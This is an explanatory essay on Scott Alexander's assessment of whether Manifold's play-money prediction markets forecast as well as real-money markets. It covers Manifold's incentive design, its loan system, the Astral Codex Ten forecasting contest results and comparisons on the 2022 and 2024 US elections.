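# Scott Alexander on whether Manifold's play-money forecasts can be trusted like real-money markets

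## Why would anyone forecast carefully for play money?

Scott Alexander is an American psychiatrist and essayist who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, where he posts regularly about forecasting, especially prediction markets, under the heading Mantic Monday. A prediction market sells shares that pay a fixed sum, usually $1, if an event happens and nothing if it doesn't. When a share in "the Democrats will win the next election" trades at 20 cents, traders collectively put the chance at 20%. Alexander explained in his prediction market FAQ of December 2022 that any other price would offer somebody easy money. If an expert puts the chance of an event at 90%, a trader who trusts the expert will buy at 30 cents, then at 45 and 60, pushing the price up until it reaches 90 cents and no profit remains. The argument depends on people wanting the profit, and it isn't obvious that anyone does on a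 site that pays in tokens.

Three of the sites Alexander compares use real money. Polymarket takes bets in cryptocurrency and in 2022 barred US citizens. Kalshi operated legally in the United States but could list only a narrow range of questions. PredictIt ran under a special deal with regulators that capped stakes at $850. Metaculus has no betting. Its users state probabilities, and the site combines them into one forecast and awards points for accuracy. Manifold, which opened to the public in early 2022, lets any user write a question, take bets on it and later declare the answer. Its currency is mana (M$ in early posts), play money that users could buy with dollars but not simply turn back into cash. Each newcomer started with M$1,000.

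US law in 2022 treated most real-money prediction markets as gambling. Manifold reminded its users that the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates contracts on events, had shut down earlier ventures such as Intrade. A start-up could try for an exemption, which few got, or issue play money straight away.

Manifold's launch post lists Alexander as a funder, alongside the AI researcher Paul Christiano. The money came from ACX Grants, Alexander's own small-grants programme, so he was not a neutral observer of the result. That may be a reason to discount his enthusiasm a little, though he was critical of the site's incentives when he first examined them at length.

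### Points, and why nobody boasts about them

In Astral Codex Ten's *Play Money And Reputation Systems* (21 February 2022), Alexander wrote that he used to be "really skeptical" of forecasting without money, but that Metaculus and Manifold had made him less so. A site can reward absolute accuracy, which is how close a forecast is to the truth, or relative accuracy, which is how close it is compared with other people's forecasts. Rewarding only absolute accuracy would be silly, because people could get rich by saying 99.999% to "will the sun rise tomorrow". Manifold, like real-money markets, rewards only relative accuracy, so a trader profits by being less wrong than whoever took the other side. Metaculus rewards both. Each forecast is partly a bet against other users and partly a bet with the house, so the first person to see a question with no forecasts has some reason to answer it.

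The other choice is whether the points sum to zero. In a zero-sum system, one forecaster's gain is another's loss, so a positive score means the forecaster is better than average. Manifold was slightly worse than zero-sum because it took 5% of traders' profits in fees. Metaculus is positive-sum, so forecasters gain points on average. On one Metaculus question about Ukraine, a forecaster stood to gain 58 points if Russia invaded and 32 if it didn't. Metaculus wants many forecasters, and most people would be right to avoid a contest they should expect to lose.

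Alexander illustrates his objection to free points with two imaginary forecasters, Susan and Randy. Susan researches each question for an hour and is always right. Randy spends ten seconds on each question and enters his gut feeling, so he answers 360 in the time Susan answers one. On the Ukraine question, a maximally correct answer earned about 200 points, and a lazy answer chosen to collect the free points earned about 50. At those rates, Randy's 360 forecasts earn 90 times as many points as Susan's one. That is the most he could gain over her, since it assumes he never runs out of questions, and one reader pointed out that the free share shrinks as more people forecast.

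None of this gives Randy a reason to lie. A commenter on Astral Codex Ten calculated that a forecast of 60% earned 57 points whether or not Russia invaded, while 90% earned 136 if it invaded and lost 215 if it did not. Someone who believes 90% and forecasts 90% expects 0.9 × 136 − 0.1 × 215, or about 101 points. Someone who believes 60% but forecasts 90% expects to lose about 4. Honest forecasting is therefore the best strategy on each question, and only the total score is distorted, because it grows with the hours a person puts in.

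Alexander thought this was why Metaculus points had never become a source of reputation. People boast of their IQ or their bench press, but he had never heard anyone mention a Metaculus score in conversation, and nobody had ever asked for his. Still, he admitted that the system somehow worked, and that its leaderboard included people he knew to be excellent forecasters. A Metaculus employee replied in the comments that tournaments, which carry cash prizes, use a different scoring rule, so a high place there does mean beating other forecasters. That is a fair defence of the tournaments, but it also implies that the site needed another rule once money was at stake.

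### What mana is good for

Manifold's bets leave Randy nothing to farm. But why would anybody want mana? Alexander's main answer is that it is a reputation system in disguise, because a pile of mana shows that its owner has beaten other people. Since Manifold sells mana, the pile alone proves little, and so the site ranked users by trading profit instead. Alexander thought this worked. His readers thought it half worked. Profit grows with the stake, so a forecaster with a 1% edge who buys ten times as much mana can post ten times the profit, and Manifold's team confirmed that the user then at the top of the table had bought some. Fake accounts offered a cheaper route. Each one came with M$1,000, and the leader's whole profit was M$6,719, so a cheat with a dozen dummy accounts could have them all lose to a main account and pass that figure. (Nobody had evidence that the leader had done so.)

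Mana also buys questions. To open a market, the creator put up a stake at some starting price, and Manifold encouraged people to see this as a subsidy, a sum for better-informed traders to win. Alexander doubted it. Half the time the question concerned the creator's own life, and the other half it concerned something the creator cared about a lot, so the creator usually knew more than anyone who might bet. That looked to him like smart money, which others should be scared of. Perhaps the whole thing held together because everyone was having fun, he suggested, in which case a stake of $1 would do just as well. (One reader asked why, if he knew better than the market, he was asking it anything.)

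A change in Manifold's design largely resolved the doubt. By May 2022, as Congdon described in *Manifold Markets* (2022), traders were betting against a pool of mana instead of waiting for an opponent. The creator's stake goes into the pool, and the further traders move the price, the less of it the creator gets back. In an older FAQ, Manifold told creators they "should always expect to lose mana" this way. The stake therefore became a real subsidy, though a small one of M$50 by default.

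Manifold's answer to people who asked why they should care about fake currency was that they could turn mana into charitable donations, at M$100 to the dollar. According to Manifold, users had bought about $130,000 of mana by 2024, while the company was on track to pay out more than $500,000 in donations, mostly from a grant. That spring it cut mana's donation value to M$1,000 to the dollar, and *You probably want to donate any Manifold currency this week* urged users to give their mana away before the change.

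### The wrestler at 9%

In February 2022, Manifold's traders gave Dwayne Johnson, the wrestler and actor, a 9% chance of becoming president, though he had no political experience and had not announced a campaign. Alexander called the price "inexcusably wrong" and asked why nobody was correcting it. According to the site, if he bet a newcomer's entire M$1,000 against Johnson, the price would fall only to 2%, which he still thought too high, and he would make M$35 when the market paid out two and a half years later.

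That is 3.5% in total, or 1.4% a year (Alexander rounded it to 1%). At M$100 to the dollar, someone who was right would earn 35 cents.

*Problems with Manifold's Loan System*, a later essay on the same problem, gives the general rule. Traders pay for a bet now and collect later, so they value a share at less than its probability. If other bets return r a year, a share certain to pay M$1 in 2.5 years is worth 1/(1 + r)^2.5 today. If r is 10%, that is M$0.79. A trader who is certain that Johnson will lose, but who can make 10% a year elsewhere, won't pay more than that for a NO share. That trader won't buy NO until YES rises above 21%, and so would leave a price of 9% uncorrected.

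In his December FAQ, Alexander describes a test in which he spent $200 worth of play money pushing up a market on whether Austin Chen, one of Manifold's founders, would face a felony charge. The price went from 5% to 95%, and within an hour other users had brought it back to 5%. The same play money hadn't been enough incentive for traders to shift the Johnson market, but here a quick trader could multiply a stake within the hour.

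Being able to sell early doesn't correct the price in the Johnson market if every trader wants a return for the time they hold a share. One commenter argued that it should correct the price immediately. If people are willing to wait one year but not two and a half, the price will be right a year before the end, so somebody will buy two years before the end to sell at that point, and so on back to today. But a buyer who wants 10% for holding the share this year needs the price to be 10% higher next year, and these discounts compound just as they would for one person who held the share until the end.

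Two other causes, unrelated to patience, were Manifold's payout rule and doubt that market creators would resolve their markets properly. When Alexander wrote, a winner's payout depended on the state of the market at the end as well as the price at the time of the bet, so a trader who was right early earned less if others later came to agree. Kevin Zielnicki, a user, pointed this out in a blog post that commenters cited. Manifold's *Bounties*, a page of rewards to helpful users, lists M$10,000 to him for criticism that led the company to replace the mechanism. Congdon observed that betting on a "sure" market is really a bet that its creator will resolve it honestly, or at all, and a few percent of doubt about that can wipe out a profit of 3.5%.

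The preference for quick bets is less specific to play money than Alexander's post might suggest. Commenters pointed out that professional gamblers with real money also prefer quick bets, and that an obscure first-round tennis match attracts more money than nearly any question outside sport. Alexander added the point to his FAQ, explaining that if stocks return 5% a year, nobody sensible will correct a 4% error in a market that pays out in twelve months. But a real-money trader compares a slow bet with the stock market, while a Manifold trader compares it with every other badly priced question on Manifold, and those can return far more than 5%. Outside capital won't correct the slow markets either, because nobody buys mana with dollars to earn 1.4% a year in mana.

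Alexander's other example is weaker. He listed about six books he might review and opened a market for each on whether the review would get more than 125 likes if he wrote it. Only 44% of his past book reviews had done so, yet the markets put every book above 44%, including a dry textbook on a famously incomprehensible school of psychoanalysis. He guessed that people were voting for books they wanted him to review, and that nobody would lock up mana for a year to bet the other way on a market he might cancel. One commenter thought that odds near 90% might be correct, because anyone who had bet YES could add a like, recruit friends or invent accounts, while nobody could take likes away. Another noticed that betting NO made Alexander less likely to review the book, which made the bet less likely to pay out. Tied-up mana may have played a part, but these prices are weak evidence of that because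 so many other explanations fit them.

### The loan

Alexander proposed that Manifold give every user an interest-free loan of M$10 in each market, usable only in that market. Unlike free points, the loan wouldn't give away reputation, because a borrower who only matched the market would break even and one who did worse would lose. He would have bet his M$10 on NO in the Johnson market and made about M$1. He estimated that if all of Manifold's roughly 200 users did the same, the price would drop to 1%.

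Only the first borrower would make M$1, though. If M$1,000 bet on NO earns M$35 in total, a hundred borrowers betting M$10 each would average M$0.35. A loan removes the cost of correcting a price but adds little reward, and a couple of hundred people would still have to bother betting.

He recognized that a borrower might immediately sell the position and put the proceeds into a question that resolved sooner. He also expected some balances to fall below zero, though this didn't much bother him. Commenters added that people could create fake accounts, borrow through them, and deliberately lose the money to their main accounts. Manifold's team shared this worry but noted that people could already do much the same with the M$1,000 given to every new account. The team also relayed an idea from Robin Hanson, an economist who has long championed prediction markets, for three currencies: one for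 questions lasting under a month, one for those lasting up to a year, and one for longer questions. People could spend a shorter-term currency on longer questions but not the reverse. Holders of long-term mana would then have no better use for it than correcting long-term prices.

Manifold chose to offer loans, and on 14 March 2022 it awarded Alexander M$5,000 for the idea. Sempere (2022), in *Forecasting Newsletter*, reported in early April that Manifold was lending users their first M$20 in any market. It later switched to lending traders 2% of the mana still locked in a bet each day, which they repaid when the market closed. A trader who bet M$1,000 got back M$20 the next day, M$19.60 the day after, and about half the stake within five weeks.

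*Problems with Manifold's Loan System* argues that gradual loans barely help. Its example is a fair coin flip that pays out after a week, for a trader who values mana 1% less for each day of delay. A M$100 bet is worth −6.8 to this trader without loans and −6.6 with daily loans of 1%. Interest of 1% a day would bring it to −0.07. These figures are correct, but a week is too short for loans to make much difference. They help more in the Johnson market, with 2% daily loans and the trader who can earn 10% a year elsewhere. If NO is certain, betting M$100 on it at the 9% price is worth about −13 without loans and about +6.5 with them. With loans, the trader would keep buying NO until YES fell to roughly 1.6%. On long questions, which were the ones that worried Alexander, loans can remove most of the disincentive to bet.

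That result assumes traders can keep borrowing, and Manifold has not always let them. It withdrew loans at the end of April 2024 while moving towards cash prizes, but by mid-2025 heavy traders were taking them daily again. Manifold's *New financial system* (2026), posted in January, added larger loans that charge interest and paid traders 5% a year on their positions. The company soon dropped the 5% because users were creating fake markets to collect it. According to a later Manifold FAQ, free loans continue at 1 to 3% a day, but users without a subscription cannot owe more than the net value of their account. Users at that limit have to ration their borrowing, and several traders complained that quick bets had again become the better use of it.

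It is unclear whether any of this made distant forecasts more accurate. Manifold credited Alexander's idea with helping, but when a user asked in 2026 for data showing that long-term markets had a problem, the developer answered that "things can always be better!" In the debate under *Margin loans are good, and complement interest payments* (2026), one trader doubted that returns were the main obstacle. The trader suggested that people avoid distant questions because they get no feedback for years and can't be sure Manifold will still exist at the end. If so, better loan terms won't persuade many of them.

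In February 2022, Alexander wrote that Manifold was running on fun and early goodwill, and he wondered how it would grow beyond them. By December he was telling ordinary readers of Astral Codex Ten to open a Manifold account, partly because most of them would lose and he preferred that they lose play money. In 2024 he said soft incentives had worked better than he expected. But in the FAQ he also described a limit that no loan scheme addresses. He wanted the best forecasters to hunt for mispricings full-time, in firms like Goldman Sachs with hundreds of brilliant people competing to find each error the moment it appears. "Play money won't get us there," he wrote, because people will do only so much work for mana.

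## How did Manifold score in the Astral Codex Ten contests?

In February 2022, Alexander hosted a forecasting contest for his readers. Entrants gave probabilities for a fixed list of events, so the organisers could grade individuals, averages and market prices on the same questions. Market prices, most of them Manifold's, beat nearly everybody that year. In the next contest, Manifold finished behind a plain average of the entrants' forecasts, and Alexander wondered whether the market was making its traders' forecasts worse.

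### Scores and percentiles

Sam Marks (2022), a Harvard graduate student who ran the first contest with Eric Neyman, explained to entrants why good calibration isn't enough. Forecasters are well calibrated if the events they rate at 60% happen about 60% of the time. Someone who picks a team at random in every basketball game and gives it a 50% chance of winning will end the season almost perfectly calibrated, but those forecasts give no information about which team will win. A scoring rule rewards both calibration and informativeness.

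The 2022 contest used a logarithmic scoring rule. The penalty on each question is −ln p, where p is the probability the forecaster gave to what happened, and the lowest total wins. A forecaster who gives an event 90% loses 0.11 points if it happens and 2.30 if it doesn't. One who answers 50% loses 0.69 points either way. If the true chance is 70%, a forecaster who says 70% loses 0.61 on average, and one who says 90% loses 0.76, which is worse than answering 50%. Overconfident people can therefore finish below somebody who answers 50% to everything, and 11% of entrants finished below that score.

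Alexander reported results as percentiles, meaning the share of entrants that a forecast beat. A percentile doesn't show how large the gaps between scores were, and it depends on who else entered. The same person's percentile can also change a lot from year to year. Alexander finished at the 54th percentile in 2022 and the 88th in 2023.

The top places are partly luck, and some entrants gamble for them. Ryan Kupyn, who won in 2022, said he had chosen answers to maximise his chance of coming first. He thought people were underrating the risk that Russia would invade Ukraine, so he also shifted his answers on inflation and asset prices in the direction an invasion would push them. He thought he would have done much worse than average without an invasion. Five of the top 15 from 2022 entered again the next year and averaged the 88th percentile.

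### 2022: a market score assembled by hand

The first contest had 508 entrants and 71 questions. The organisers found market estimates for 61 of the questions, and Alexander says his comparison covers only those. (His published score for answering 50% throughout is 40.21, but 61 questions would give 61 × ln 2, or 42.28. The published figure fits 58 questions, and he doesn't explain the difference. The ranking should be sound as long as everyone was scored on the same list.)

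Alexander (2023) reported that the median superforecaster, someone earlier tournaments had identified as unusually accurate, finished at the 84th percentile, as did a simple average of all 508 entrants' answers. The average of the 12 superforecasters' answers reached the 97th percentile, and "prediction markets" reached the 99.5th, ahead of 506 of the 508 entrants.

Averaging works because people's errors partly cancel, which doesn't happen when many people copy the same error from one person. It may have worked less well than usual here, because entrants could see Alexander's own probabilities, and any question they left blank was scored as if they had given his answer.

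Alexander said the markets had won an unfair comparison. Entrants could spend at most five minutes on each question and couldn't consult markets, while traders could research for as long as they liked. The time limit may not have mattered much, though. In the 2023 contest, entrants who had unlimited time and could see everyone else's forecasts had almost the same median score as those with five minutes, although different people chose each version.

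Marks and Neyman thought the markets had been at a disadvantage too. Most of the prices came from Manifold markets with fewer than ten traders, only a few months after the site began. They suggested that the markets probably did well anyway because only the most knowledgeable people bet on a given question, whereas most contest entrants answered every question.

Some of the market numbers were also improvised. In a post explaining their sources, Marks (2022) gave a 73% chance that unemployment would be below 5% in December. Manifold's five bettors put it at 49%. The nearest Kalshi market gave a 92% chance that unemployment would never go above 6%, which Marks adjusted to 80% for the 5% threshold, a step he called "completely unprincipled". The 73% matches an average that gives the adjusted Kalshi number a little over three-quarters of the weight. Unemployment ended the year below 5%, so the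 blended forecast lost 0.31 points, while Manifold's price alone would have lost 0.71. Marks found no market for a question about interest rate rises, so he agreed to use a reader's estimate from the prices of interest-rate options.

The 99.5th-percentile score therefore came from a mix of play-money prices, real-money prices and Marks's judgement. A Manifold staff member later cited it as Manifold's own result.

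### 2023: behind the average

Alexander (2022) announced the second contest that December, with 50 questions he hoped would become a common standard for comparing forecasting sites. Manifold and Metaculus had agreed to take part, and he hoped others would join, but the results include no real-money market.

The rules in Metaculus' *ACX 2023 Prediction Contest* (2022) gave two ways to enter. Blind Mode, which closed on 10 January, allowed five minutes a question and barred entrants from looking at markets or other entries. About 3,300 people took part. Alexander then released their answers, and about 460 people entered Full Mode by 1 February, which allowed any sources and calculations. Entrants who skipped a question received an average score for it.

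Neyman graded the entries with Metaculus's scoring function, which put the median entrant at zero. Alexander noted in *Open Thread 323* that the best score was 0.275 and the worst was −2.185. The worst entrant was therefore about eight times as far from the median as the best. Alexander (2024) gave the percentiles in *Who Predicted 2023?*, shown here beside the previous year's.

| Forecast | 2022 | 2023 |
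|---|---|---|
| Median superforecaster | 84th | 70th |
| Average of all entrants | 84th | 95th |
| Average of superforecasters | 97th | between 95th and 98th |
| Samotsvety, a forecasting team | no entry | 98th |
| Metaculus | no entry | 99.5th |
| Prediction markets | 99.5th (mostly Manifold) | 89th (Manifold only) |

(Samotsvety's result comes with an asterisk. One member did the work, and the team sent in its answers late for legal reasons, so Alexander had to trust that they dated from January.)

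Manifold's markets had between 80 and 1,500 traders each, about 150 on average. Manifold scored in the 89th percentile, which would be good for one person, but Alexander had come within a point of that on his own. He wrote that the median answer of 150 randomly chosen entrants would have beaten Manifold. He concluded that "The market mechanism seems to be subtracting value!" and suggested that someone double-check.

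The result is odd because traders can use a public average too. From 10 January, anyone could download the Blind Mode answers, average them and bet on Manifold wherever the price differed. If the average was clearly better, these bets offered an easy profit, though only in mana and often not until the end of the year.

### Did the market make the forecasts worse?

One commenter checked the results using Manifold's prices at the Blind Mode deadline. In that ranking, the median of the entrants' answers came first, Manifold a close second, and the mean last. Alexander had reported that his "participant aggregate", which was a mean, comfortably beat Manifold. The commenter asked what could explain the discrepancy.

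The commenter put the gap between the median and Manifold at a likelihood ratio of less than two to one, which is less than 0.69 (ln 2) logarithmic points over the whole contest. A forecaster loses 0.69 points by answering 50% on one question instead of being certain and right. By this measure, Alexander was correct that a median beats Manifold, but the gap is so small that it hardly needs explaining.

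One bad price could produce a gap of that size. Another commenter recalled that on question 14, one user with a lot of mana at one point owned most of the YES shares and pushed the price to about 90%, and the answer turned out to be no. When an event doesn't happen, a price of 90% scores 1.61 points worse than a price of 50%. The commenter didn't say whether the price was that high on the dates used for scoring, but used the example to illustrate a general weakness. Markets give more weight to people who bet more, so a price can end up reflecting one person's view.

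The contest's 50 questions were also not all independent. Three were about whether particular cities would change hands in the war in Ukraine. Two others were about whether Donald Trump or Ron DeSantis would be the leading Republican candidate at the end of the year, and anyone who was wrong about one was probably wrong about the other.

The dates did not put Manifold at a disadvantage. Alexander took its result from somewhere between the scores of its January and February prices, so its traders had, if anything, more recent news than the Blind Mode entrants.

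But even a large gap wouldn't show that the market mechanism caused it. Manifold's traders were not a random sample of the contest's entrants, and one commenter guessed that the entrants were better forecasters on average. To separate the mechanism's effect from the forecasters' skill, someone would have to assign forecasters at random to a market or a poll.

There is better evidence that Manifold's prices were easy to move. In mid-February 2023, two weeks after Full Mode closed, the blogger and former trader Zvi Mowshowitz went through the contest's markets and bet where he disagreed. He later graded himself in *2023 prediction evaluations*. Manifold gave Ukraine a 28% chance of taking Luhansk, and Metaculus gave it 13%. His M$250 bet on NO, worth $2.50 to a charity, lowered Manifold's price to 25%. Ukraine didn't take the city. Of the first 30 markets in his review, he made money on 21,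 lost money on eight, and presumed that the other had been cancelled. Many of these were bets against unlikely events, which usually win. Still, he made a little over M$2,100 on those markets, which suggests that a good forecaster could find real errors in the prices, although some of the profit came from trades later in the year.

Manifold's users mostly blamed the site's youth. One frequent user wrote in 2024 that most of the current top traders had not joined by the time of the contest, or hadn't had enough mana to move prices. The creator of a Manifold market on whether the site would beat Metaculus in the 2024 contest similarly said that Manifold had been "just a lot smaller" at the start of 2023. Traders in that market nevertheless gave Manifold an 18% chance.

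The 2022 result weakens the growth argument that small markets explain the poor result. The site was even younger in 2022 and its markets had fewer than ten traders each, yet the market score was close to the top. Chance, Marks's adjustments and the real-money prices could each have contributed to that score, but nobody has published a breakdown.

The evidence that Metaculus was more accurate than Manifold is stronger than the evidence that a plain average beat Manifold, partly because it doesn't come only from the contest. Before the 2023 results came out, a Metaculus employee compared the two sites in *Predictive Performance on Metaculus vs. Manifold Markets*, using 64 yes-or-no questions that a bot had copied from Metaculus to Manifold. The comparison used the Brier score, the squared gap between the forecast and the outcome (1 or 0), averaged over the life of the question. Lower scores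 are better. Metaculus scored 0.084 and Manifold 0.107, and Metaculus was ahead on 48 of the 64.

The employee declared the conflict of interest and listed other problems with the comparison: the questions suited Metaculus's users, many were about Ukraine, and Metaculus had far more forecasters on them. Someone replied that some of the Manifold markets had probably seen fewer than ten trades. So the comparison shows which site had the better forecasts on those questions, but not how Manifold would have done with as many forecasters as Metaculus.

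Early in 2023, Alexander thought it plausible that larger markets would "totally blow away all other participants" that year. After seeing the results, he changed his mind, mainly concluding that Metaculus beats prediction markets and that markets are useful because they are faster and easier to set up. However, he based this conclusion about prediction markets in general on one play-money site.

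### An entry that started from Manifold's prices

Ezra Karger, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago and research director of the Forecasting Research Institute, beat all but four of the entrants in 2023. (Alexander counts 4,215 entrants here, though his other figures add up to about 3,760.) Karger had come seventh in 2022, so Alexander suspected that the 2023 result was mostly skill.

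Karger entered Full Mode and began by collecting Manifold's prices. He compared them with the Blind Mode answers of superforecasters who had given the S&P 500 and Bitcoin each between a 30% and an 80% chance of rising over the year. This filter removes people who think they can easily outguess financial markets. He gave the superforecasters less weight on questions where news had arrived since they answered. Finally, he applied his own judgement, and his forecasts on six questions differed by more than 15 percentage points from the average of Manifold and his chosen superforecasters.

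His result suggests that Manifold's prices had some value, since a very good forecaster chose to start from them. It doesn't show how much they contributed, because he never published a score for the same method without them. One commenter pointed out that Full Mode entrants could look at Metaculus, so beating it was less impressive than it seemed. Alexander accepted the point, but noted that most of the others in Full Mode had not beaten Metaculus.

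### The contests since 2023

Metaculus took over running the contest in 2024. Its *ACX 2024 Prediction Contest* (2024) lists 42 questions and ranks entrants by peer score, which compares each forecast with others on the same question. Metaculus hid its combined forecast until after the deadline so entrants couldn't copy it. One winner, a quantitative trader who goes by ErrorMargin, had previously "only dabbled" in forecasting. Alexander announced the winners a year later in *Open Thread 369* (2025), after a delay to recalculate some scores, but he published no comparison with Manifold.

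Alexander didn't publish a Manifold score for the 2025 contest either. He reported in *Open Thread 419* (2026) that the forecaster Peter Wildeford came first out of 2,975 entrants and that two bots came 9th and 11th. *ACX 2025 Prediction Contest Retrospective*, a review by the entrant Entropic Thoughts, gives the combined Metaculus forecast a Brier score of 0.17 on the 32 yes-or-no questions that resolved, compared with 0.25 for answering 50% to everything. Comparing Metaculus with Manifold would require Manifold's prices on the same 32 questions.

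Alexander announced the 2026 contest in *ACX/Metaculus Prediction Contest 2026*. Readers suggested the questions, and Metaculus took a snapshot of everyone's forecasts on 17 January. The contest has a $10,000 prize pool and again allows bots. There are no final results yet because it covers events up to the end of the year.

In *Try The 2025 ACX/Metaculus Forecasting Contest*, Alexander said he had hoped to set up a fair comparison with Polymarket, a real-money market, and prove his thesis that it "usually underperforms Metaculus", but had never got around to it. None of the published contest results score Manifold separately against Polymarket or Kalshi. The only real-money prices known to have been included are those Marks mixed with Manifold's in 2022.

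## Has Manifold beaten real-money markets on wars and elections?

Alexander's contests never scored Manifold separately against a real-money site, so the comparison has to rely on events that many sites covered, nearly all of them American elections. Manifold did better than Polymarket in 2022 and probably worse in 2024, but both results depended heavily on which party did better that year.

### Ukraine, February 2022

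On 14 February 2022, ten days before Russia invaded Ukraine, Manifold's traders put the chance of an invasion at 36%, and the price barely reached 50% before the war began. A few days later, Alexander reviewed Clay Graubard's comparison of forecasting sites and added that Manifold had done worse than all of the sites in it. He advised readers to trust Metaculus more than Manifold "until further notice".

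The sites had asked slightly different questions, with different end dates. Someone who expected Russia to attack in the summer should have given a low probability on a question that closed in spring and a high one on a question that closed in December. Alexander thought the comparison was fair only if a later invasion had never been likely. He had some reason to think it wasn't likely, since Russia couldn't keep its troops at the border indefinitely and would have had to send them home and bring them back.

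He also listed forecasts for the rest of the war, and Metaculus did better on some but not all. It gave a 69% chance that Kyiv would fall by 1 April, and Manifold gave 54% for 2 April. (Metaculus required Russia to hold six of the city's ten districts, while Manifold left the decision to the market's creator.) Kyiv held, so Manifold was closer. Metaculus was closer on whether Russia would invade another country that year, giving it a 12% chance, while a very small Manifold market gave 30%.

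None of this compares play money with real money. Alexander found nothing about Ukraine on Kalshi, and the closest Polymarket market he quoted was on whether Volodymyr Zelensky would still be president on 22 April.

### The 2022 midterms

In autumn 2022, forecasters disagreed about whether to believe polls that showed a close race for the US Senate. Alexander reported in *Mantic Monday 10/17/22* that Manifold's price for a Republican win was 5 points higher than FiveThirtyEight's poll-based forecast, while PredictIt's was 17 points higher. His own estimate was 47%.

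firstsigma, in *What can we learn from scoring different election forecasts?*, scored the probabilities each platform showed the day before the vote. The ten questions, as Manifold lists them, covered control of both chambers, six Senate races and the governorships of Texas and Pennsylvania. The score is a rescaled logarithm that gives 10 for certainty in the right answer and 0 for answering 50%, which works out as 10 + 10 × log₂ p, where p is the probability the platform gave to the actual result.

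Metaculus came first and FiveThirtyEight second. Manifold scored near the average, ahead of Polymarket, which beat PredictIt. A separate play-money tournament for the Salem Center came last. It ran on Manifold's software but had its own currency and different users.

Most of that order comes from one question, control of the Senate, which the Democrats kept. The table applies the formula to that question alone. The figures for FiveThirtyEight, Polymarket and PredictIt are approximate because they come from working backwards through firstsigma's published calculations.

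| Platform | Chance of a Republican Senate | Score on that question |
|---|---|---|
| Metaculus | 46% | 1.1 |
| Manifold | 58% | −2.5 |
| FiveThirtyEight | about 58% | about −2.6 |
| Polymarket | about 66% | about −5.6 |
| PredictIt | about 71% | about −7.7 |
| Salem tournament | 74% | −9.4 |

firstsigma warned against reading much into the order. The races all depended on how far the polls were wrong and in which direction, so an election is closer to one data point than to ten. Manifold had given the Democrats 42% and Polymarket about 34%, so the result favours Manifold by a ratio of roughly 1.24 to 1. A reader who began with no opinion about which site was better should end up 55% confident in Manifold. firstsigma's rough estimate was that it would take 10 to 50 similar results to reach the usual standard of statistical significance, and FiveThirtyEight had existed for only eight election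 cycles.

One of Manifold's largest traders, firstsigma, had decided to trust FiveThirtyEight and held by far the biggest position on the Democrats keeping the Senate. Much of the other mana in Manifold's election markets followed either FiveThirtyEight or the real-money sites. So Manifold beat Polymarket largely because one person with a lot of mana copied a good source. The Salem tournament had essentially the same trading rules, but either had no such trader or had one who leaned the other way.

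firstsigma did think play money might have real advantages. Nobody pays tax on mana, and a trader's stock of it depends more on past forecasts than a bank balance does. But one election can't show whether those advantages matter. *Loss for Prediction Markets in the Election* makes the problem plain: as *Loss for Prediction Markets in the Election* points out, prediction markets leaned Republican compared with FiveThirtyEight in 2018 and 2020 as well, and in those years it helped them.

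Alexander discussed the midterm scores in *Mantic Monday 1/29/24* (2024), replying to an article by Jeremiah Johnson on the markets' poor record in elections. He conceded that the real-money sites seemed worse than the alternatives, but was encouraged that Manifold had come close to FiveThirtyEight and beaten all the real-money sites. He later added a note about Maxim Lott, who had compared markets with FiveThirtyEight over a longer period. Lott considered the markets' poor showing specific to 2022 and the overall record a tie. By November 2024 Alexander was describing Lott's results as a win for FiveThirtyEight "by a hair". Lott's comparison covers real-money markets, so it doesn't show how accurate Manifold is.

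In the same January post, Alexander noted that the sites gave different odds for a rematch between Donald Trump and Joe Biden. Metaculus and PredictIt had it even, Manifold favoured Biden and Polymarket favoured Trump. "Shouldn't really be possible, should it?" he wrote. He attributed the differences to the users, saying Manifold had many young people and rationalists and Polymarket had gamblers. He went with 50-50 because Metaculus and the election forecaster Nate Silver both did. Biden withdrew that summer, so the forecasts were never tested.

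### Sixty per cent or fifty

On the eve of the 2024 election, Polymarket and the other real-money markets gave Trump about a 60% chance of beating Kamala Harris, while Metaculus, Manifold and Nate Silver gave him about 50%. Many people took Trump's win as a victory for real money. Alexander disagreed in *Congrats To Polymarket, But I Still Think They Were Mispriced* (November 2024). He praised Polymarket for calling states early and accurately on election night, but thought its Trump shares had been about ten cents too expensive.

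His argument starts with a coin. Suppose you are 90% sure it is fair and think there is a 10% chance that it lands heads 60% of the time. You flip it once and get heads. By Bayes' theorem, the chance that it is fair is now

0.9 × 0.5 / (0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.6) = 0.88.

Heads was likely either way, so seeing it tells you little. Someone who started at 50-50 and saw five heads in a row should still think there is a 29% chance that the coin is fair. If Metaculus is the fair coin and Polymarket the biased one, Trump's win lowers a person's confidence in Metaculus from 90% to 88%, while a Harris win would have raised it to 92%. At this rate, the real-money markets' favourite would have to win twelve elections in a row before that person thought Metaculus and Polymarket equally likely to be right.

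The arithmetic is correct and works for any starting opinion, but it leaves out some evidence because it uses only who won. Manifold and Polymarket also had prices for swing states and Senate races. Benjamin Shindel, a Manifold user, had set up a market there on which of the two would be more accurate over the whole election, and promised to score them on many questions at several dates. Soon after the vote, he wrote that Polymarket looked like the winner. Its odds had been higher for Trump in basically every swing state and for Republicans in Senate races. He thought Manifold's forecasts were quite good and Polymarket's "even better", but other users later reminded him that he still hadn't posted a final score.

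firstsigma had predicted in the comments that Shindel's market would be largely a coin flip on whether the country moved left or right. That looks correct. Manifold was less favourable to Republicans than Polymarket in both elections, which helped it in 2022 and hurt it in 2024. On the main question of each year, the evidence favours Manifold by 1.24 to 1 and then Polymarket by 1.2 to 1, which nearly cancels out. Someone who began with no opinion would be 51% confident in Manifold after both.

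Manifold was clearly worse only at keeping up on election night, which Shindel attributed to Polymarket having more and faster traders. Eric Neyman, who had helped run the first Astral Codex Ten contest, spent eight hours that day trading on Manifold, doubled his play money and rose to tenth place on its all-time leaderboard.

### Why Alexander began at 90%

If the election hardly changes anyone's mind, the argument depends on what they thought before it. Alexander was highly confident in Metaculus partly because of its record. He cited the midterm scores, Lott's comparison, and his own contest, in which Metaculus had beaten Manifold. In a poll, Manifold's users had also rated Metaculus above both Polymarket and themselves.

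The evidence that Manifold has beaten real-money markets is weaker than it sounds. Alexander wrote that every non-money forecaster had beaten every real-money market in 2022, which is true only if the Salem tournament doesn't count. The contest result compares two sites that don't use real money. Most of the evidence is about Metaculus, and it supports Manifold mainly because Manifold's price happened to be near Metaculus's.

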